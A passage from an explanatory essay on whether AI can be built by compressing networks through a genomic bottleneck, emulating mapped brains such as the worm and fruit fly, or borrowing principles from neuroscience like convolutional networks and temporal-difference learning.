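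The p-network for digits had 636,010 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). With random values it got 10 per cent of the digits right, no better than guessing, and ordinary training raised this to 98 per cent. A g-network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, produced a p-network that got 94 per cent right without further training. One with 613 parameters produced a p-network that got 79 per cent right. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell back to the level of guessing, so the g-network had captured more than the general range of the weights.

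Harder tasks gave similar results. A p-network 92 times larger than its g-network classified small colour photographs by subject with 76 per cent accuracy before training, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained network. A p-network about 3,500 times larger than its g-network played the video game BeamRider almost perfectly from its first game. A simulated cheetah could run well on its first attempt, though in the main test its p-network was only 4.9 times larger than the g-network.

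The brain's wiring would need to be compressed by a factor of at least several hundred thousand, far more than any of these networks achieved. Some of the networks' compression was also easy, because artificial networks usually have many more weights than they need. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that engineers can often delete 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy.

On the other hand, the g-network need not grow much as the p-network grows. Labels for 86 billion neurons would need 37 bits each, whereas 10 were enough for the digit task. If the g-network with 1,973 parameters kept the same shape, it would need about 2,600 to generate all the connections among those neurons. But most of the wiring diagrams it could generate would be useless, and nobody knows whether any diagram with such a short description would work as a brain.

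Shuvaev and colleagues also hoped that compression would keep the most generally useful features of a network, but the evidence for this is mixed. A g-network trained on digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. A g-network trained on photographs helped with reading house numbers. When only the first layer was carried over, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy of the weights. Carrying over the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. Compression gave the photograph network a head start but did not make it learn faster afterwards.

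The simulated cheetah gives the best reason to think that a bottleneck can improve a design. Without compression, it often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. The compressed versions ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues made gravity 50 per cent stronger, the compressed cheetah did badly at first but adapted much faster than a direct copy of the uncompressed one, which had to unlearn tumbling and sliding.

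Zador suggested that the small size of the human genome might itself be an advantage of this kind, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large. The comparison shows that our genome could have been larger, but not that a larger one would have made our brains worse.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to networks made of repeated parts. The researchers trained a module of 20 to 80 neurons on a short memory task, then added copies of it as the task became longer. In one task, the network received a string of ones and zeros and had to report whether the sum of the last n digits was odd or even, for every n up to a maximum. Each copy kept the original's internal wiring, so only the connections between modules and the final output still had to be learned.

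Learning those connections directly means training more weights with every added module. With modules of 80 neurons, each link between two modules has 6,400 weights, so a chain of 39 modules has 243,200. Hamidi and colleagues instead trained a small g-network to generate these weights from each neuron's position and the module's number. The number of parameters to train then hardly increased as they added modules. For the smaller modules, the generated networks also withstood random changes to their weights better than directly trained ones did.

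This supports the idea that reusing a circuit makes a short description possible. But the tests covered only two small memory tasks, and some g-networks were slow to start learning, depending on their random starting weights.

Both experiments used gradient descent rather than evolution. Shuvaev and colleagues also wrote what the p-network had learned back into its "genome", which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. Engineers can therefore find compact rules for some abilities without an evolutionary search. They also don't need to compress a network into a genome, because they can copy all of a trained network's weights into its successor.

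### Whether a short genome means an easy design

Kurzweil took the size of the genome as a sign that engineers could recover the brain's design. According to Hiesinger, AI researchers such as Jürgen Schmidhuber use the same figure to dismiss the genome, arguing that a gigabyte is so little that only learning matters.

The amount of design is still large by human standards. At the rate Turing estimated, sixty programmers would need about 300 years to write 6.4 × 10⁹ binary digits, even if they already knew what to write. Much of the genome may have little to do with the brain, so the brain's design could take far fewer digits. Kurzweil's optimism is reasonable if the question is whether the finished design could fit into a program that people could write.

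The length of a design is a very poor guide to how long it will take to find. A rule of only 140 bits is one of about 10⁴² possible rules, which is more than the number of operations in Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution. A good search method can ignore most of those rules.

A short program can also take a long time to run. Zador gives the example of a rule to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. The rule is easy to write down, but following it takes an enormous amount of computation.

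Myers objected that a genome means nothing without the development that turns it into an organism, and Hiesinger describes how much a gene's effect can depend on that development. A mutation that makes a common enzyme 5 per cent more active may not affect the heart or kidneys. But if one type of neuron happens to be forming connections at that moment, the extra energy could speed it up, so that it makes more connections of one kind and fewer of another. Hiesinger says that nearly every human gene is used by some cell while the brain develops, and that few of these genes are specific to the brain.

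Myers therefore has the stronger argument about the genome itself, because nobody can cut a short brain program out of it and read it separately. That leaves open whether an engineer needs this program, which depends on enzymes, or could write a different one that doesn't involve cells.

### Hiesinger's case for growing networks

In his 2021 book *The Self-Assembling Brain*, Hiesinger argues that engineers can't get humanlike intelligence without growth, because growth gives a brain information that no shorter process can supply. The genome then has to evolve by trial and error, because nobody can predict what a change to it will do.

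Hiesinger explained the argument in a January 2022 interview on the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*). Someone who had never seen an apple tree couldn't tell from the DNA in an apple seed what would grow from it. Biologists know only because they have seen other seeds grow. Some biologists expect that they will eventually know enough to work out the tree from the seed, but Hiesinger doubts it and supports his doubt with an example from mathematics.

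The example is rule 110, a procedure for filling in rows of black and white squares. The colour of each square depends on the square directly above it and that square's two neighbours. The new square is white if those three are all black, all white, or black only on the left, and black otherwise. If the first row has a single black square, and 1 stands for black and 0 for white, the first six rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001.

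A child could follow rule 110, but the pattern it produces becomes extremely complicated. In the 1990s, a colleague of the physicist Stephen Wolfram proved that the rule can carry out any computation, given the right starting row. Hiesinger concludes that the only way to find out what row 1,000 looks like is to fill in every row before it. He admits that rule 110 is far too simple to be a good model of a brain, but argues that if even this rule is unpredictable, a genome surely is too.

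An evolutionary search would need much more computation if it also had to simulate growth. Hiesinger describes a search in which each candidate has a few dozen genes that interact over a few hundred steps to produce a network's weights. The program must repeat those steps for every mutation it tries. He says even this very simple version of development takes orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary training and had never produced better results. He suggests computers may still be too slow for the method to show its value. That is possible, but it means his recommendation is based on the analogy with biology rather than on results.

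### Whether growth rules out other designs

The mathematics of rule 110 doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The proof shows that no general shortcut answers every question about where the pattern will lead, but particular cases can still have shortcuts. If the first row is entirely white, for example, row 1,000 will be white as well. An unpredictable pattern can also take little computation to simulate. To reach row 1,000 from a single black square, a computer fills in about 500,000 squares in a fraction of a second. Simulating the growth of an embryo takes a lot of computation because cells are complicated.

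A different machine can produce the same result without following the same steps. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so someone could choose a starting row that makes it add two numbers. The only practical way to get the answer might be to fill in every row, but a pocket calculator would give the same answer without any of those rows. Similarly, even if nobody can predict how a genome grows into a brain that recognises faces, engineers can build face recognisers by other methods, and they have built many.

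Hiesinger's claim about information needs a similar correction. Running a fixed rule adds computation but no information, in the sense used in the arithmetic above, because the rule, the starting row and the number of steps completely specify row 1,000. In a real brain, chance and experience add information as well. Hiesinger emphasises that experience has to arrive at the right time, because an animal deprived of sight or sound during a critical period may never develop certain abilities. Training can also give an artificial network computation and experience. The network lacks the particular set of rules that evolution found, but Hiesinger would have to show that no other rules work.

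He doesn't claim this for intelligence in general. He says people might build something more intelligent than a human in many ways, but that it wouldn't be a human intelligence, because that would require every one of the brain's molecules. This standard is too strict even for humans. *Lost in translation* argues that the genome is too small to make much of the brain's functional architecture the same in everyone, yet people with different brains all have human intelligence.

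In one of Hiesinger's own experiments, researchers killed half of the cells in part of a fly's visual system early in its development, and the finished result still looked fine. The surviving cells spread out and filled the space. Hiesinger explains that each neuron follows its own program and connects with whatever partners it finds. A system that can still form after losing half its cells probably doesn't depend on the exact position of every molecule.

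Read fairly, his argument is that engineers haven't matched everything evolved brains can do. His favourite example is the monarch butterfly, which weighs about half a gram and migrates thousands of miles. He says nobody is close to training a randomly connected network to do all that it does. That was a reasonable challenge, but engineers may fail to meet it because the machine lacks the right training or body, not because it lacks a genome.

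Hiesinger's argument is much more damaging to a plan that starts from the genome than to one that copies an adult brain. Working out a human brain from its DNA will probably require simulating its growth, including many of the molecules that Myers thought essential. An adult brain has already done most of its growing. A copy of its wiring would include whatever the rules, chance and experience had produced, so the person making the copy wouldn't need to separate their effects. But Hiesinger calls this plan a pipe dream too, because nobody knows how much molecular detail a working copy would need.

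## Copying the wiring of a whole brain

Copying an adult brain would skip evolution and growth, but Hiesinger doubted that a copy could include enough detail to work. Researchers can now test this because they have complete wiring diagrams for a worm and a fruit fly.

### Sandberg and Bostrom's plan

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same results as the original, whereas an emulation reaches them through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event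 or report that it couldn't.

The plan has five steps:

1. Scan the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and take an image of each one. The thinnest fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the images have to show details of around 5 nanometres.
2. Reconstruct the wiring. Software aligns the images, corrects for damage, follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses.
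3. Assign properties to the neurons and synapses, such as what type each one is and how strongly it responds.
4. Simulate the result on a computer, together with a body and surroundings.
5. Test each stage against nervous tissue whose behaviour is already known.

Sandberg and Bostrom think this requires little understanding of the brain as a whole. The builders need a complete list of parts and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. They could have both without knowing why the parts produce intelligence. But Sandberg and Bostrom admit that the builders need some theory to decide which data are relevant, and most of the difficulty is in the third step.

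The plan also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on every small-scale detail. For example, a program that emulates an old games console has to reproduce the bits in the console's memory, but it can ignore the currents in the transistors. Turbulent water lacks this separation, so nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones. If brains lack it too, emulation may be impossible. At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most participants thought a model would need a level of detail somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the chemistry inside them. Two thought it might have to include the states and positions of protein complexes, at least at first.

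An engineer who only wants artificial intelligence can accept a less exact copy than someone who wants to preserve a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom list emulating an individual as a harder goal than "species generic" emulation, which behaves and learns like a typical member of the species. Such a copy could lose all its donor's memories. But it would still need the brain's ability to learn, and a scan of dead tissue doesn't show learning.

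### The worm with 302 neurons

The worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after about 15 years of work in which they traced neurons through printed images with coloured pens. The diagram contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which let current pass directly from one cell to another. Nearly forty years later, Zanichelli and colleagues could cite models that reproduce a few of the worm's behaviours, but no full emulation.

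The main reason is that the diagram doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs. To measure this directly, researchers have to dissect a worm and record from one cell or a few at a time. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had measurements for only a small share of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage. It had to estimate the rest from other species. Standard models of neurons don't help much, because most of the worm's neurons seem to send signals that vary by degrees instead of firing all-or-nothing pulses.

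Many signals also bypass the wiring. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to cells that share no synapse with the sender. Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and recorded how others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the anatomy, partly because of chemicals released outside synapses. This is the best evidence that a map of synapses alone isn't enough.

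White's team combined images from five worms to make the 1986 diagram, so it doesn't describe any single worm. Worms of the same strain have mostly the same contacts between neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. This variation is a problem for anyone who wants to emulate a particular worm, but it is encouraging for an engineer, because both worms crawl and feed, so many of the differences can't matter much for those abilities.

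The best recent models fill the gaps by fitting to recordings from real worms. BAAIWorm (2024) has 136 detailed neurons and a simulated body, and its builders adjusted the properties of the synapses until the neural activity resembled the recordings. The model zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. Simeon and colleagues left out the wiring and trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The results suggest that predicting two minutes would take about 30 times as much data, or recordings from some 8,400 worms.

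The worm shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough, but emulation may still be possible. Researchers couldn't activate the worm's neurons with light until 2005, and nobody has recorded 90 per cent of them at once. Few people have tried, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulating any brain.

### What the fly's connectome predicted

In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. That came to about 19 minutes per neuron, whereas a team in 2018 needed over 11 hours to trace each neuron.

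Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome into a working model with very few additions. Each model neuron has a voltage that rises or falls with its inputs and leaks away between them. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The push that one neuron gives another each time it fires is

push = W × s × n,

where n is the number of synapses between them, and s is +1 if the first neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. Shiu's team took n from the connectome and s from software that guesses a neuron's chemical transmitter from its appearance. W is the same for every synapse in the brain, and it was the only number they had to fit. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

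They then activated taste neurons and touch-sensitive neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. In some experiments, researchers had silenced a neuron to see whether the fly still fed or groomed itself, and in others they had switched one on with light. The model's predictions were right in 91 per cent of 164 cases. It also correctly predicted that a little-understood type of taste neuron inhibits feeding.

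That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it shows that the wiring contains a lot of information about which neurons drive which behaviours. The forum post *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes another test, in which the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, and concludes that the wiring tightly constrains what the model does. But feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to a taste or a touch, and Shiu's team had set W using one of the same circuits. The model also leaves out gap junctions and most chemical signalling, and its neurons are silent until stimulated, unlike those in a living brain. This account of Shiu's results comes from Zanichelli's report, which Shiu co-authored.

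Lappalainen and colleagues used a different method to find the missing properties. They modelled about 45,000 neurons in the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. The wiring came from electron microscopy, but nobody had measured most of the neurons' response times or synapse strengths. They assumed that all neurons of one type share the same values, which left far fewer values to find. They then used gradient descent to adjust those values until the network could estimate how objects were moving in scenes from an animated film.

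They never fitted the model to recordings of neurons, yet many of its neurons came to respond as their real counterparts do. For instance, the model's T4 and T5 cells responded to motion in particular directions, as real ones do. When the researchers altered the wiring or swapped excitation and inhibition, the model's neurons no longer matched the real ones. A correct wiring diagram and a correct guess about the circuit's purpose were enough to recover much of what the scan had missed. That guess is much easier to make for motion detection than for most of a human brain, where nobody could write down the right task for each region.

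### The embodied fly of 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that follows a taste to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, the chief executive seemed to confirm on X that Eon had uploaded a fly. Millions of people saw the posts.

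Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain is Shiu's model, and Shiu was on the team. The body is an existing simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program feeds taste and touch signals into the brain model, reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. The program uses two types to steer, for example, and another to set the walking speed.

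The model's neurons control the legs only through a separate program, which the engineers had trained to imitate walking flies. They also chose by hand how much each command neuron affects the movement. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but much of what looked lifelike in the video came from the trained program, not the copied brain. The fly's vision was "decorative", because it hardly affected what the fly did. The model also has no hunger and can't learn. Eon Systems warns that the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

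Two weeks after the announcement, another group showed why lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulated brain is accurate. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a network based on the worm's connectome that controls a virtual fly's body. If training can make the wiring of a legless worm walk like a fly, then a virtual fly that walks well may also have the wrong wiring.

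In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a much better test, which is to train an animal before scanning it and see whether the emulation remembers the training. Eon's demonstration didn't include such a test. Nobody seems close to passing one. Carboncopies describes a $100,000 prize for the first person to read a non-trivial memory from a static brain scan, and the prize is still on offer.

Better maps should at least reduce the need for hand-made connections to the body. The FlyWire map covers only the brain and omits the nerve cord, which controls a fly's legs and wings and contains about 33,000 neurons in males. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports on a map, published in Nature in June 2026, of the whole nervous system and its connections to the rest of the body. With such a map, a team could try to replace Eon's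 trained walking program with the fly's own circuits.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The MICrONS consortium, which began in 2016 and published its main results in 2025, mapped one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. This is about 0.2 per cent of the brain and contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before preserving the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse for nearly 20 hours over six days. They can therefore compare the wiring and activity of the same cells, which was not possible with the worm and fly maps.

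Most of the map is still uncorrected software output. By January 2025 people had checked and corrected just over 1,700 axons, about one for every 70 neurons. The cube also cuts off fibres that run to and from the rest of the brain, so a model of the cube needs made-up inputs.

The equivalent human sample, from the temporal cortex, is also about a cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons.

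### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram's Blue Brain Project, one of the two simulations that Horgan criticised, tried to build detailed models before anyone had large connectomes. By 2024 it had produced a model of part of a young rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons.

The researchers built the model from data on different animals rather than copying any one rat's brain. They placed neurons of 60 shapes at realistic densities, connected them wherever their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the number of synapses matched measurements. Some of the data came from mice, older rats and other parts of the cortex. The finished model had realistic background activity, responded to a simulated touch on the whiskers much as living cortex does, and reproduced some experiments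 in which researchers had switched neurons off.

The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a brain is only "realistically connected in the statistical sense". This matters because many combinations of settings can produce the same overall activity, so matching that activity doesn't show that the model has the right mechanism. Shiu's model of the fly strengthens the objection, because it used crude neurons with real wiring and could predict what particular neurons do. A model with detailed neurons and statistical wiring can't do this for any real animal, because its neurons don't correspond to real ones.

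The Human Brain Project, which Markram also conceived, was far larger. The European Commission selected it in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years, and its best-known aim was to simulate a human brain. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested in 2014 that the project was too narrow and badly run, and Markram soon lost control of it. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed brain atlases and a shared computing platform for neuroscience, but it did not simulate a human brain.

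Its failure is evidence against simulating a brain without the data to build it, more than against copying one. Computing power was not the main problem. Others have since run very simplified networks nearly the size of a human brain, and the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a simulation of mouse cortex on a supercomputer. None of these simulations copies the wiring of an individual brain.

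### What a mouse or human connectome would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's wiring diagram cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost per neuron falling towards $1 by 2030. The table shows each figure multiplied by the number of neurons.

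| Cost per neuron | Fly (140,000) | Mouse (70 million) | Human (86 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,500 (worm, 1986) | $2.3 billion | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $100 (recent zebrafish work) | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 (projected for 2030) | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |

The $100 figure may be too low for mammals, whose neurons are larger and have more complicated branches. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites 2023 estimates for a mouse by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Correcting the traces by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron.

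On these figures, correction makes up more than 95 per cent of the total cost, so the price depends almost entirely on how much of the correction software can do. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods have reduced the most important errors at least tenfold, and that correction now costs about as much as imaging. If that holds for a whole brain, a mouse connectome would cost roughly half a billion dollars, which a large research programme could afford.

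Nobody has started mapping the wiring of a whole mouse brain. The largest projects under way aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain's volume. The Allen Institute leads one of these projects, which is planned to take five years using two microscopes with 91 beams each. Zanichelli and colleagues think that 40 to 50 such microscopes could image a whole mouse brain in the same time, though scaling up the project in proportion would require about 90. Changes in US government funding in 2025 seem to have disrupted another project, led by Harvard, although the work continues.

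A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so at the Wellcome Trust's rate the imaging alone would take 300,000 microscope-years. Finishing in ten years would require 30,000 electron microscopes. The imaging would cost $600–900 billion, several times the $86 billion in the last row of the table. Better software alone can't bring the cost down to $86 billion, because the imaging also has to become about ten times cheaper. The raw images would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives, though compression could greatly reduce this.

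Expansion microscopy may make imaging faster. It swells the tissue with a gel until a light microscope can show details that once required an electron microscope. One team enlarged mouse cortex 16-fold and traced its wiring at a resolution of about 20 nanometres. Another team gave neurons random mixtures of 18 proteins, which act as a barcode. Each protein is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes, and software can use them to match separated pieces of the same neuron. This made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour.

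### Filling in what the map leaves out

Electron microscopy shows where synapses are and how big they are. It reveals very little about which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels a neuron uses, and these determine how strongly and quickly the cell responds. Ordinary connectomes also tend to miss gap junctions, and they can't show where neuropeptides go. Above all, a connectome records a single moment, so it doesn't include the rules by which synapses change, and a copy without those rules couldn't form new memories.

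Recording from living neurons can supply some of the missing properties, but it works best in small, transparent animals. Researchers have recorded more than 70,000 of the roughly 100,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva, about once a second for two hours, and they are now mapping the wiring of the same fish. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, under 2 per cent of the brain, recorded twice a second. Many neurons fire too fast for recordings at these rates to catch each pulse. Light also scatters in brain tissue, so these methods can't pick out individual cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Depth doesn't limit the mapping of dead tissue, because technicians can slice it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect people to be able to map the wiring of large brains long before they can record all the activity.

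Even a complete recording of neural activity might not be enough, since different settings can produce the same activity. Switching neurons on and off reveals more, and a connectome makes such experiments more practical. A fly's brain has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test, but only about 0.01 per cent of them share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues propose testing only those pairs, about two million in all. This could miss some signals, because in the worm, signals often passed between neurons by routes that the synapses didn't predict.

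Fitting to a task takes fewer resources than either, as Lappalainen's fly model showed. But the more of a brain's properties come from training, the less of the result is a copy. At the extreme, Wang and colleagues used no wiring diagram at all. They trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, and it predicted how neurons would respond to new films. Its central part also worked for other mice. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who helped with Zanichelli's report, argues that a wiring diagram would be useful even if nobody ran the copy, because it could reveal the brain's rewards and learning rules.

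Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then applying those rules to mammal brains, where they can measure only structure. Expansion microscopy would help because it can label proteins as well as show the wiring. The plan is sensible, but it depends on the rules being similar across species. The worm is a doubtful guide to mammals because most of its neurons don't fire pulses. The fish looks more promising because it is a vertebrate.

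### Whether emulation could come first

The hardware needed to emulate a human brain is close to being available. The online version of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) puts the requirement at 1–3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A recent AI chip holds 288 gigabytes, so 3,500 to 10,400 of them would have enough memory, and AI companies already train models on more chips than that. Moving data between the chips fast enough would be harder. The estimate is also very uncertain, since the online version gives at least 50 times as many operations per second for a mouse as the earlier version does.

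Scanning the brain and working out the missing biology will take much longer. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) combined guesses about computing, scanning, funding and neuroscience and found a significant chance of human emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all. Nothing since then makes an early date look likely. Researchers have yet to emulate a worm, they have mapped 0.2 per cent of a mouse's brain, and each larger animal adds problems that smaller ones didn't have.

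A generic mouse emulation might come much sooner, and it would be enough to show that copying works. But it would have only a mouse's abilities, and its builders would have no obvious way to improve it without first understanding it, which copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

Emulation could still succeed first if every other method stalled, because its remaining problems are mostly problems of measurement, which can usually be solved with enough money and time. But its progress depends on AI. Software that traces neurons is the main reason a connectome costs so much less than it did in 1986, and a human connectome would need far better software and probably a great deal of automated laboratory work. The AI that makes human emulation affordable may therefore be developed first, by other methods.

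## Taking design principles from neuroscience

Engineers who can't copy a brain may still be able to borrow ideas from it. They would need only a few of its working principles and could ignore most of its wiring and chemistry. Ideally, they could use measurements of the brain to decide which designs to try, and so skip most of the search that evolution went through.

### The claim that neuroscience narrows the search

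James DiCarlo, a neuroscientist at MIT who studies vision, argues in *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (MIT School of Science, 2018) that discoveries about the brain can narrow the search for algorithms. Many different algorithms might explain any one human ability, so engineers without guidance would struggle to find the right one. Discoveries about the brain let them rule out most of the candidates. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and three colleagues made a similar case in 2017, adding that neuroscience can also confirm ideas that engineers already have. If the brain turns out to use a known algorithm, that algorithm probably deserves more effort.

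Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) argue in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that NeuroAI, the field where neuroscience and AI meet, can greatly speed up the search for general-purpose circuits by using the results of the optimisation evolution has already done. DiCarlo, LeCun and Sejnowski are among the paper's 27 authors.

Neuroscience could greatly narrow the search for a design. If neuroscientists established twenty yes-or-no facts about the brain, and each ruled out half of the remaining designs, together they would reduce a million designs to one. But this helps only if the facts are also relevant to machines. Birds flap their wings, and someone who used this fact to rule out fixed wings would have ruled out every successful aeroplane.

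The best way to test the claim is to take ideas that engineers supposedly got from the brain and check what they took and whether they had it before neuroscientists did.

### From the cat's visual cortex to convolutional networks

Convolutional networks are the strongest case of taking a design principle from neuroscience. Around 1960, Hubel and Wiesel showed cats simple patterns while recording from single neurons in the cats' visual cortex. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they called complex cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle anywhere within a small area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell combines the signals of several simple cells.

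Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) traces four ingredients of convolutional networks to discoveries about the visual system:

- Visual signals pass through a series of stages, which suggested networks with many layers.
- Neighbouring parts of the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, which led to convolution, where each unit looks at one small patch of the image.
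- Simple and complex cells suggested pooling, where a unit passes on only the strongest response in a small area.
- Neurons adjust their responses to the activity around them, which suggested ways to keep the values in a network within a workable range.

The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network along these lines in 1980. His neocognitron alternated layers modelled on simple cells, which detected features, with layers modelled on complex cells, which tolerated small shifts in position. In his interview with Middlebrooks, Zador says he believes that most of the physiologists who followed Hubel and Wiesel tried to identify what the neurons in each area responded to, expected the answer to explain vision, and took a while to recognise that seeing is a hard problem. He describes Fukushima as an exception, who put the supposed parts together to find out whether they would work.

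The neocognitron could learn which features were common in its images, but not which were most useful for a task. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs solved this by training a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes.

Both networks also relied on weight sharing: units in different places use the same weights. A detector that covers 5 × 5 pixels has 25 weights. It fits in 96 × 96 = 9,216 positions in an image of 100 × 100 pixels, so separate detectors would need 230,400 weights. With sharing they need 25, and whatever the network learns in one corner of the image works everywhere else. As far as anyone knows, the brain has no mechanism for sharing weights this way, which would require copying the strength of one synapse to thousands of others.

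The arrangement of the layers came from neuroscience, and the weight sharing and training came from engineers. DiCarlo dates the breakthrough to 2012, when computers had become fast enough to train such networks on millions of images. Zador and colleagues suggest that poor alignment between neuroscience and AI might explain the delay of several decades after Hubel and Wiesel. It can explain only part of the delay. Fukushima had the arrangement by 1980 and LeCun could train it by 1989, so for the next 23 years more knowledge of the brain was not engineers' main need.

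DiCarlo's account also overstates how closely engineers followed the brain. He describes researchers who built networks to produce responses like those neuroscientists had measured. But the network behind the 2012 breakthrough learned from labelled photographs, and nobody adjusted it to match recordings of neurons.

Engineers have since found that they can do without much of the borrowed design. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. It has to learn from its training images how much neighbouring patches matter, whereas a convolutional network is built on the assumption that nearby parts of an image matter most to each other. Hubel and Wiesel's discovery therefore seems to have reduced the data and computation engineers needed when both were scarce, but the design it inspired wasn't the only one that could recognise objects.

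### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. Its main difficulty is that a reward often comes long after the action that earned it. For example, a chess player may lose because of a mistake made thirty moves earlier. Temporal-difference learning deals with this by correcting each prediction of future reward as soon as a better one is available, instead of waiting for the end of the game.

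Let V(s) be the total reward that the learner expects from situation s. When it moves from s to the next situation, s′, and receives a reward r, it calculates the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It then adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

Suppose that a light comes on at unpredictable times and is always followed by juice worth 1. The learner starts with no expectations, γ is 1, and the learner corrects half of each error. On the first trial, the error δ is 1 when the juice arrives, and the value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.5, so the error is 0.5 when the light comes on. It is 0.5 again when the juice arrives, and the value of the light rises to 0.75. On the third trial, the errors are 0.75 and 0.25. After many trials, nearly all of the error occurs when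 the light comes on. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is about −1 at the time it was due.

In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz found the same pattern in monkey neurons that release the chemical dopamine. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey unexpectedly received juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, they fired at the signal instead. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that these recordings matched the temporal-difference error.

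By then engineers had been using the method for years. Richard Sutton had published a general account of it in 1988, and in the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro at IBM used it to train a program that played backgammon nearly as well as the best human players. According to Stanford HAI, experiments on classical conditioning, in which animals learn that one event predicts another, inspired the algorithm, which then changed how neuroscientists interpreted dopamine.

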